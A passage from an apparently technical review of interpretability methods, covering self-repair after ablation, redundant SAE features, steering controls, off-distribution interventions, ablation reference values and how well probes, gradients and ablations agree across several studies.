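The same information can also be present at several tokens. If a letter contains the words "favourite", "colour" and "neighbour", an attention head can use any of the three as evidence of British spelling. Removing the feature at "colour" leaves the evidence at the other two words.

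Removing the feature at every token solves this problem within one layer but not across layers. If an attention head in layer 8 has already copied the information to the final token, removing the feature from "colour" in layer 12 leaves that copy in place. The copy may even activate a different feature, in which case removing the first feature at every token in layer 12 also leaves it in place.

### Later components that compensate

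Later components can also partly restore the output after a removal, which researchers call self-repair. In 2023, a study of the name task in GPT-2 Small identified backup attention heads that take over when a researcher removes the main heads that write the name. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B that year and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalization. Removing a vector can shorten the activation, and rescaling the activation to a standard length then strengthens everything that remains. They also found neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

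The compensation can be nearly complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads changed the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those heads and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to compensate for an ablation oppose the signal all the time, not only after something is removed. Removing the signal also removes their opposition to it. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to the logit difference and a later one subtracts a quarter of whatever the early one adds. Together they contribute 3, so removing the early neuron lowers the logit difference by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to have compensated for the remaining 1, but it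 follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the answer's logit difference. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of later components at each step. A dormant backup should switch on at some point, while the contribution of a component that always opposes the signal should change steadily. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91).

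This is good evidence for standing opposition in one task, among components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because they promote or suppress words about truth. It is less clear that standing opposition explains every backup. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule. But Gong and colleagues found that the size of the effect of removing a single head from the intact model barely distinguished backup heads from others.

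Removing a feature from the intact model raises the metric if the feature was already pushing it down, but has no effect if the feature is a truly dormant backup. Researchers can therefore detect only the first kind with this test.

These experiments all used attention heads, neurons and similar components, not SAE features. Later components read from the same residual stream, so they could compensate for a feature's removal in the same way, but the experiments don't measure by how much. A follow-up experiment could remove a feature twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers held at their original values. The difference between the two effects would include both compensation and the feature's normal influence through later layers. Tracking individual later components would help to separate them.

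### The case for steering in both directions

Danilov and colleagues conclude that researchers should steer features instead of removing them, because several features can carry the same information. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its speaker when it answers as the default Assistant, plays a character such as a talking dog, or writes a story. To steer each selected feature, they added its decoder direction at every token, scaled to plus or minus twice the feature's highest activation, and had another language model describe the changes across 72 outputs.

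The researchers say removal produces false negatives because other features may carry the same information and because the model may recover it from another token. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour that they "knew it was tied to", but they report no figures. Their wording also assumes that the behaviour depended on the feature, which is the point at issue. If they inferred the tie from activations or from steering, the lack of an effect could be a correct result.

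Steering doesn't always reveal the effect of a redundant feature. When either feature is enough, F stays at 1 as long as b is 1, so steering a in either direction has no effect. Steering can work if later layers add up the evidence, for example if F is the smaller of 1 and a + b. Removing a then leaves F at 1, but pushing a down to −1 cancels b and lowers F to 0.

The same formula shows how steering can mislead. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, steering a down by 1 still lowers F to 0, even though a was inactive and contributed nothing.

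In the persona study, for example, Danilov and colleagues found a feature in layer 9 that, at the tokens they recorded, was active only when the model was about to write a story. Yet steering it in a conversation with a character made the Assistant step in and comment on how to play the role. If the feature is inactive in such conversations, removing it there has no effect, and the lack of effect is not a false negative.

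Negative steering raises the same problem. Danilov and colleagues found 11 features for vivid narration that made the model sound like the Assistant when suppressed. One of them is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, but the edit subtracts twice its highest activation from every token. To test whether the feature is necessary, the edit would instead set it to zero, along with any features that could replace it.

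Random directions provide a check on the steering results. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if its effect was consistent across most outputs in at least two groups. In the three layers studied, 36, 30 and 20 of 50 random directions passed the same test, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a feature is special. Of the 529 selected features, 15 made the model behave like the Assistant, but none of the 86 random directions that passed did. If these directions had that effect as often as the selected features in the same layer, one would expect three or four to show it. Finding none suggests that the Assistant effects depend on the direction, but the comparison is small.

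### Finding the other carriers

The most direct remedy is to remove all the features suspected of carrying the information together. Hoang and colleagues did this with their copying features, and it reduced accuracy much more than removing matched random sets did. As with the joint suppression in the steering grid, the controls should match the length of the whole edit.

Removing a group of features together can only reveal redundancy among the features in that group. If any one of three features is enough to produce the output and the researcher removes only two, the output doesn't change. Grouping features by similar decoder directions or labels should find many concepts that are split across features, but it can miss the "lion" feature and copies in other layers.

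Gong and colleagues propose a search that starts from a known set of important components. They measure the effect of removing each candidate before and after removing that set, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the first small case, feature b and an irrelevant feature with the same activation both have a slope of zero, and removing either one has no effect. Once a is gone, removing b changes F by −1, while removing the irrelevant feature still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove in general that scores from the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

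In the name task, their method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals and 67% for the best gradient method on the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the method wasn't just finding heads that matter in any damaged model. It needs about two runs per candidate for each prompt, or roughly 400 runs per prompt for 200 features. But the main set has to be found first, and if two backups can replace each other, the method still misses both.

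Some behaviours have no backup that such a search can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models and searched again. The new search found almost nothing, though the paper doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

Another approach is to search for a minimal set of components by removing them as long as the behaviour survives. Chen and colleagues point out that such a set needs only one branch of each OR gate. If either a or b is enough to produce the behaviour, the search discards whichever it tries first and keeps the other. A feature missing from a minimal set may therefore be just as capable of producing the behaviour as one in it. Chen and colleagues propose running one search by removal and another by restoration. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates,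 and those found only by restoration belong to OR gates. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or connections whose effects add up can be misclassified.

### Pairwise terms

Removing features in pairs can reveal redundancy between two features. Testing every pair among 200 features takes 19,900 joint removals per prompt, but second derivatives can estimate their effects with less computation. In the first small case, the second-order term for removing both features is exactly −1, although the gradient is zero. If any one of three features is sufficient, however, F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), and the pairwise second derivatives are zero too. Removing any two features changes nothing, so the redundancy appears only when all three are removed.

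In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the effects of single features and pairs of features predict the joint effect of removing several. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed random subsets of them and recorded the output. They fitted a predictor to the results from 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others, in three language models and six tasks.

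Adding up one fitted effect per feature ranked the subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including effects for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996. An additive model also fitted learned features better than rotated versions of the same directions in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left about 2% of the variance unexplained for learned features and 12% for rotated ones.

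These results are encouraging for combining features, but they don't validate single removals from the intact model. Each fitted effect is averaged over subsets that are missing, on average, half the other features. In the first small case, the same method gives each feature an effect of −0.5, although removing either one alone does nothing, and the additive model still explains two thirds of the variance there. The experiment also leaves everything outside the 16 features in place, so it can't detect a backup in another feature or at another token.

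Steering effects were less additive. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the response on a set of exam questions. A model with only single-direction effects had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the measured response. Adding pairwise interactions raised this to 0.779, which still left 39% of the variance unexplained. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients for 16 features and 20,101 for 200, and fitting them freely requires at least as many runs as coefficients.

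### Effects on a later dictionary

Researchers can also measure how removing a feature changes the features of an SAE in a later layer. If removing one of two redundant features doesn't change the output, it may still change an intermediate feature.

Comparing how features affect later features can help to find absorption. Removing the general L feature on "ladder" and removing the "lion" feature on "lion" should both weaken a later feature for words that start with L. This shared effect would connect the two features, even though they are never active on the same token. But if the later SAE has absorbed the letter in the same way, it has no feature that responds to both removals. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might also have similar effects without either having absorbed the other. And a change in a later feature may not affect the output.

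### Why a group result doesn't settle each member's role

Removing a and b together changes F from 1 to 0 in each of the following networks.

| Network | Removing a | Removing b | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = a | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| F = b | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| F = (a + b)/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| F = ab | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Removing both features together can't show whether one produced the whole effect, both contributed, or either would have been enough. Single removals distinguish these five networks, but they aren't enough for larger groups. If the last network also has a third feature c with no effect on F, every single removal gives zero and removing all three gives −1, so c looks the same as a and b. Removing the features in pairs is necessary to show that c is irrelevant.

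One of Hoang and colleagues' groups has nine features and therefore 512 combinations, which is feasible to test on a modest number of prompts. A group of 20 features has more than a million. Even when every combination has been tested, a redundant feature has no single fixed effect. In the last network in the table, removing feature a changes nothing while feature b is present but changes F by −1 once b is gone, so a claim about a has to include whether b was present.

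## Can an effect be trusted when the intervention creates activations the model never produces?

A model's later layers learn during training to process the activations that real text produces. An off-distribution intervention gives them activations that no real text would produce, so the change in the output may come from the network's reaction to unfamiliar values and have little to do with the feature's ordinary role.

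### Two ways to leave the natural distribution

An edit that is too large can create activations the model never produces. Suppose a feature's highest activation on any text is 8, and a later neuron takes the feature's activation z, computes max(0, z − 12) and adds the result to the logit of "bridge". On real text the neuron always outputs zero. Clamping the feature at 40 makes the neuron output 28, and the model writes "bridge". Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a component a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and point out that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

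An edit can also combine values that are each ordinary but never occur together. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but replacing the second entry of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The same can happen with SAE features. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may be active only when a general feature for bridges is active too. Zeroing the general feature while the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active then creates a combination the model never produces, even though the general feature is zero on most tokens.

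*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tested whether arbitrary combinations of features behave like real activations. The researchers made a synthetic activation by replacing each active feature of a real activation with another of similar frequency, keeping the strengths the same. They then moved a real activation towards the synthetic one in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the model's final layer changed fastest.

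| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Features matched on frequency and on their similarity to the strongest feature | 43.5 |
| Features matched on frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52.5 |

The combinations matched only on frequency behaved more like random points than like real activations. Part of this difference comes from distance, because these targets were further from the starting point, and the gap between the two kinds of synthetic target shrank when the researchers used relative steps. The results of a second test are harder to attribute to distance. Adding small amounts of noise to real activations changes the final layer little, but even the better-matched combinations were more sensitive to noise. These results come from one early layer of GPT-2 Small, on prompts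 of ten tokens.

### A right answer by the wrong route

A small network from Grant and colleagues shows how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. The network adds up three hidden units, and a positive total means class A. To make the network classify B inputs as A, a researcher adds the average difference between the A and B activations to their activations.

| Activation given to the network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
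|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edited inputs produce the answer A. The first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second uses unit 1, as a natural A input does. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

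Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the answer stays the same. It changes, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the original success. But the last row of the table, which follows from their weights, shows that the check is too strict. The nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. The check would also reject the second edited input, which used no hidden pathway. An average of natural activations isn't always a natural activation, so mean ablation can also produce activations outside the natural distribution.

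An off-distribution edit is harmless if it only moves the activation in directions that later layers ignore. Whether it matters also depends on the claim. For example, someone who only wants the model to write about bridges may not care which neurons produce the word. But an edit that looks harmless on the test prompts can change the output elsewhere. When Grant and colleagues add a third class C to their network, a signal from the context has to exceed 1.25 for the network to classify a natural B input as C, but 0.75 is enough after the edit to the first B input.

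In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The interventions changed a verb between "is" and "are" or a pronoun between "he" and "she". None used SAE features.

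The edited activation's distance from real ones couldn't be used to identify successes that relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, these successes were farther from the nearest real activation than genuine ones in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, compared with 50% for guessing. They were usually closer, so a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

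A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. This test ranked the cases correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

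In the GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, although the test often misses unnatural combinations of activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on the verb task relied on such neurons. That method searches for a direction that changes the answer, which may not be the direction that normally carries the information.

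Searching for an effect makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained the unrestricted version of this method on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. This rate doesn't apply to SAE features, because an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, not by searching for an effect. But a researcher who steers with thousands of features and keeps the few that work best is also searching, and some of those features may rank highly because of hidden pathways.

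### Lost information and strange inputs

Suppose a feature's activation z is 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half. The rest of the network outputs z − 5, which gives the right answer, −1 or +1. Let the loss be the squared distance from the right answer. If a researcher replaces z with a constant r, the network outputs r − 5 on every text, and the average loss is

1 + (r − 5)².

Mean ablation sets r to 5 and gives a loss of 1, all of it from the missing information. Zero ablation removes the same information but raises the loss to 26. The additional 25 comes from the network's response to a value it never normally receives. Resample ablation gives a loss of 2 because half the time it supplies the value for the opposite answer.

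*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, it replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

r* = the r that minimises E[L(M_r(X), M(X))].

Here M(X) is the original model's output on a text X, M_r(X) is the output with the activation fixed at r, and L measures how far apart they are. In the toy example r* is 5, the same as the mean, but in a nonlinear network the two can differ. Researchers find r* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose a replacement without regard to the text, so each amounts to one constant or an average over several, and none can do less damage than the best constant, r*.

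The paper compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using the name task. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Replacing zero with a better constant therefore reduces the measured importance of a typical component by about nine tenths.

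The ranking of components also depends on the ablation method. One alternative replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which changes little besides the relevant information. Its rank correlation was 0.907 with optimal ablation, 0.828 with resample ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and 0.590 with zero ablation.

These figures may overstate the problem for sparse features, because attention heads rarely output zero, while sparse features are usually zero. The paper also attributes the whole excess over optimal ablation to spoofing. That is fair for measuring how much information about the text a component carries, but a network can also depend on a component whose output never varies.

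### Choosing the reference value

This example compares a feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 5, with one that is active on every token at a strength between 4.8 and 5.2. The table gives the edits as multiples of the decoder direction.

| | Active on 1% of tokens | Always active |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.05 | 5 |
| Zero ablation, where the feature is active | −5 | −4.8 to −5.2 |
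| Mean ablation, where the feature is active | −4.95 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Mean ablation, where it is inactive | +0.05 | never occurs |

Zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same for the rare feature, but they test different things for the constant one. Later neurons may have learned offsets that cancel the constant 5, so setting the feature to zero shifts them all and could wreck the output on every text. That would show that the network relies on the constant being there. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the small variation, so it may change nothing, which would show that the network doesn't use the feature to tell texts apart. Optimal ablation would probably agree with mean ablation here, so it is also unsuitable for testing whether the network needs the constant.

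Zero is a natural value for a sparse feature if the feature is often inactive in texts like the ones under test when the other active features are roughly the same. Zero is not natural for features that are active on almost every token, and it may not be for rare ones. A feature for French might be active on only 1% of all tokens but on every token of a French text. Zeroing it there creates activations for French text without the French feature, which the network may never produce otherwise. Zeroing 50 features at once can also create an unnatural state, even if each is often zero individually.

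In an informal test on Gemma-2-2B, the choice between zero and mean ablation changed the direction of an effect. The test measured how ablating attention heads changed the activation of an SAE feature for repeated words in the same layer. Zeroing one head lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while setting the head to its mean output raised it by 7%. The zero ablation alone would have suggested that the head drives the feature. For another head and another feature, both methods lowered the activation by about 30%.

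One explanation is that the head never outputs zero on real text, so setting its output to zero disrupted the network. But the mean came from the same 2,000 test sequences, and every one of them contained a repetition. If the head's output signals repetition in much the same way in all of them, the mean preserves that signal, and the head may still drive the feature. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help distinguish between these explanations.

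The same sensitivity affects whole circuits. Researchers often score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating how much of the original logit difference remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about what to ablate, where, and with which replacement value. In its tests on known circuits, seemingly minor changes to these choices often changed the scores significantly. Because a score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, scores from different kinds of ablation aren't comparable.

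### What the reconstruction error adds

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction is also an off-distribution intervention, even if no feature is edited. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that reconstruction errors can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damages the model's predictions more than the size of the error would suggest. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (wesg, 2024) compared reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In every layer, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and the loss showed a similar gap. SAEs' tendency to underestimate activations did not explain the difference.

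Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to the choice of random points. The original baseline was isotropic, so every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is more sensitive to those directions. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference between two of them as the direction. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, errors in these directions did about as much damage as the SAE's errors. The match varied considerably between layers, but it was generally closer than with the isotropic baseline. SAE errors are therefore still harmful, but they no longer look unusually harmful for their size.

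Reconstruction error can distort the measured effect of a single feature. Suppose the right answer leads its rival by a margin of 5, and running the model on reconstructions lowers the margin to 0.3. Removing a feature that contributes 0.5 would then flip the answer, although removing it from the intact model would leave a margin of 4.5. Adding the reconstruction error back solves this problem, but using the reconstruction as the baseline for both runs doesn't, because both runs then use a weakened model.

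A larger SAE may not reduce reconstruction error on the texts that matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that larger SAEs largely fail on the same tokens as small ones. If a behaviour depends on those tokens, an average reconstruction score will overstate the SAE's accuracy for that experiment. However, Giglemiani and colleagues found that reconstruction error explained very little of the difference between their synthetic activations and real ones, so bad combinations of features seem to be a separate problem.

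### Which random direction is a fair comparison?

Isotropic random directions are too weak a control for steering. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in layer 6 along the decoder directions of features that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tried, these pushes changed the output more than pushes of the same length in isotropic random directions. When the random directions had realistic covariance, the result depended on the SAE, and some features had less effect than the baseline. Directions from sparser SAEs had more effect.

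Both the steering grid and the persona study used isotropic directions, so some of the contrast they found may come from features pointing where activations normally vary rather than from anything specific to the selected features. Their more specific results, such as recipes filled with invented codes, are less open to this objection because greater sensitivity alone wouldn't obviously produce them. Random directions can also have effects that are easy to interpret. In the persona study, Danilov and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of random directions, depending on the layer, changed the tone of the text, usually towards a few moods such as "melancholic" or "atmospheric".

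*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors built from contrasting examples, rather than SAE features, against two more demanding controls. The first control shuffled the examples' labels before building the vector, which preserves the kind of text but destroys the contrast. The second used directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the controls, including ordinary vectors of equal length, stayed near zero. Matching on disruption would suit SAE features well, because two edits of the same length can disrupt the network by very different amounts.

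Ablating a feature should be compared with removing other active features, partly because an edit in a random direction doesn't usually remove anything that was present. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation towards another point has more effect if the edit subtracts part of the original activation. They connect this with Jack Lindsey's 2024 finding that removing a feature changed the output much more than doubling it, although the two edits have the same length.

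### Checking an experiment

The relative size of an edit depends on which tokens the researcher measures it on. In the steering grid for Qwen3-1.7B, the average activation length is 1,577 in the prompts but only about 840 in the answers, so an edit of length 1,000 is 63% of the average in the prompts and 119% in the answers.

Testing several strengths shows whether an effect begins within the feature's natural range. If the highest natural activation is 8, a researcher might try 2, 4, 8, 16 and 40. An effect that is already visible at 4 and grows steadily is better evidence about the feature's ordinary role than one that appears only at 40. Finding no effect at low strengths is weaker evidence that the feature has no such role, because small changes to real activations have little effect on the model's output. Gradient estimates tend to be inaccurate well above the natural range, so they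 can't replace these runs. Researchers still need to check that the output is coherent at each strength.

Setting a feature to a value taken from a real input avoids extreme activations. For example, to test a British-spelling feature on an American letter, a researcher can copy the feature's activation from the corresponding word in a British letter. This can still create an unnatural combination, because the American letter lacks the other features that normally accompany British spelling. Copying those as well makes the activation more realistic, but the experiment then measures the effect of the whole group. Researchers studying a single feature often have to choose between isolating its effect and using an activation the model could have produced itself.

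If the effect survives these checks, Liu and Chen's test can show whether it depends on later neurons leaving their natural ranges. Even if the effect doesn't depend on that, an unnatural combination of neuron activations could still be responsible.

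## How often do the measures disagree?

How often two measures disagree depends on which two are compared. Gradient estimates correctly predict the direction of an ablation's effect more than nine times in ten. Measures that use only a feature's activations are much less accurate at predicting what happens when someone changes the feature.

### Agreement by pair

Most of the evidence on gradients comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared them with ablation, steering and linear probes in four language models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict something such as the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that a truthfulness probe relies on with those that the model's answer is sensitive to. Two other studies used steering as the test. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder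 latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI, 2025) ranked features by gradient and by activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search for features that represent given concepts.

| Measures compared | Features and models | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate and a very small steering step | 380 feature–task pairs, four models | Same sign in all 380, median size ratio 1.00 | Guo and colleagues |
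| Gradient estimate and steering at five times the maximum activation | 756 feature–task pairs, four models | Off by more than half in 65% to 74% of pairs | Guo and colleagues |
| Gradient estimate and ablation | About 43,500 feature–prompt pairs, four models | Same sign in 91% to 97% | Guo and colleagues |
| Probe prediction and ablation | About 43,500 feature–prompt pairs, four models | Same sign in 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of zero as wrong | Guo and colleagues |
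| Alignment with a probe and slope of the output | 16,384 features, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Rank correlation 0.10 | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Shapley values for a classifier and steering | GPT-2 Small | Correlation of sizes 0.26 and 0.28 | Xie and Al-Moubayed |
| Input score and output score | 6,800 features, two Gemma models | Few features score high on both | Arad and colleagues |
| Output score and steering success | Gemma and Qwen models | Selecting by score helped in two studies but not in a third | Arad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues |
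| Gradient ranking and activation ranking, tested by steering | Top 100 features of each, two case studies | More of the gradient-ranked features change behaviour | Dupre la Tour and Mossing |
| Separating texts and steering | Features chosen by ten AI agents in 20 tasks, Gemma-2-9B-IT | Best averages of 92.9 and 31.5 out of 100 | Tan and colleagues |

Nobody seems to have compared ablation with steering, the two most direct tests, on a large set of SAE features. Guo and colleagues applied both to the same kind of feature–task pairs, but they compared each with the gradient, not with each other. Large comparisons of the output score with ablation or gradient estimates also seem to be missing, so it is unknown how often removing a feature with a high output score makes a difference.

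### Why natural data can't settle the effect

Researchers often find features by looking for activations that vary with a behaviour, then remove or amplify those features. Guo and colleagues prove that this variation does not in general determine the effect of removing or amplifying a feature.

Their simplest example has an activation with two entries that are equal on every natural input, H = (X, X), and an output that depends only on the second, F(x) = x₂. A probe fitted to the first entry implies an effect of 1, because on natural inputs the output rises by 1 whenever that entry does. But adding 1 to the first entry alone does not change the output, so the true effect is 0. The same could happen with two features that are always active together if the model uses only one of them.

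In general, networks that give identical outputs on all natural inputs can still differ outside the span of the natural activations, meaning all the directions one can build from the differences between them. If the average edit has any component outside this span, natural data are therefore compatible with any average effect, positive or negative. In the example, the span contains only multiples of (1, 1), so the edit (1, 0) lies partly outside it.

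The proof allows for any network formed by adding a linear function to the real one. Knowing more about which functions training produces might let someone rule some of these out.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much of a typical steering edit lies outside the span of the prompts they observed. The median was above 99.9% of the edit's length in every model. A high figure is expected because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which span at most ten dimensions. A random direction in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma-2-2B would also have about 99.8% of its length outside such a span. More varied prompts would span more directions, so the figure applies only to these small groups.

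### Three sources of the gap

A researcher with access to the model can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues split the gap between the probe's prediction and the average gradient estimate into three terms.

For a single feature, let the score S be the activation vector at the final token multiplied by the feature's decoder direction. The probe's coefficient β is the slope of the output against S on natural inputs. If an edit changes S by k on average, the probe implies a change of

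ρ = kβ.

The average gradient estimate, which they call the intervention attribution, is

α = E[Δ · ∇F],

where Δ is the edit and E is the average over prompts. Write ū for the average edit, γ for the average gradient, and v for the change in the whole activation that typically accompanies a rise of 1 in S. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e,

with

s = k(β − v · γ),

c = (kv − ū) · γ,

e = E[(Δ − ū) · (∇F − γ)].

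The first term, s, is the Stein residual. The probe fits one straight line to the outputs, while γ averages the local slope over the inputs, so the two can differ if the outputs don't follow a straight line.

The omitted-variable term c arises because, on natural inputs, a rise in the score comes with changes in other directions and at other tokens, and the probe's coefficient includes the effects of those changes. The edit changes activations only along the feature's direction at the chosen tokens.

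The third term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Ablation removes more on prompts where the feature is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong answer. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so e is zero.

Guo and colleagues give one small example of each term. The table adds the exact average effect of the edit, which follows from the formulas.

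| Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe, ρ | Gradient, α | Exact effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | e = −0.5 |

In the last example, the probe is exactly right and the gradient estimate is twice the real effect. The theorem describes the gap between the two, so a large gap does not by itself show which is closer to the real effect. Determining that requires actual interventions.

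### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, completing a sentence with the right name, and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them. The output metric was the log-probability of the right answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the probe would mostly have picked up differences between the answers.

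They selected most of the features with FDFI, a method that estimates how important each feature is for predicting the output and accounts for correlations between features.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature–task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Gradient estimate as a share of the probe coefficient, median | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Gradient has the same sign as the ablation effect | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
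| Probe has the same sign as the ablation effect | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of gradient and ablation effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of probe and ablation effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

For a typical feature, the probe coefficient was 20 to 40 times as large as the gradient estimate of steering. Both s and c were about as large as the coefficient, so neither curvature nor correlated activity alone explains the gap.

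A small ratio could also come from noise, since a coefficient estimated from few prompts can be far too large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the results they would have seen if the true coefficient equalled the gradient estimate. The median share would then have been between 7% and 23%, and none of 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median as low as the one in the real data.

The evidence that probes get the sign of a steering effect wrong is weaker. The coefficient and the gradient estimate had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the pairs, but noise alone would have produced 39% to 45%. Both values were reliably different from zero for only 141 pairs, and 27 of those (19%) had opposite signs.

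### Small steps and large ones

Gradient estimates almost perfectly matched the measured effects of small steering steps on 380 other pairs, which Guo and colleagues had selected for their large probe coefficients. The estimates always had the right sign, while the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

A gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, and these steps changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% of its value in the median case. The close match therefore mainly confirms that the calculation is correct, and larger steps are more informative.

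When the researchers added a vector equal to the feature's maximum activation, the estimate still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the FDFI-selected pairs. It was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for most pairs, but it was still closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in at least 95% of cases.

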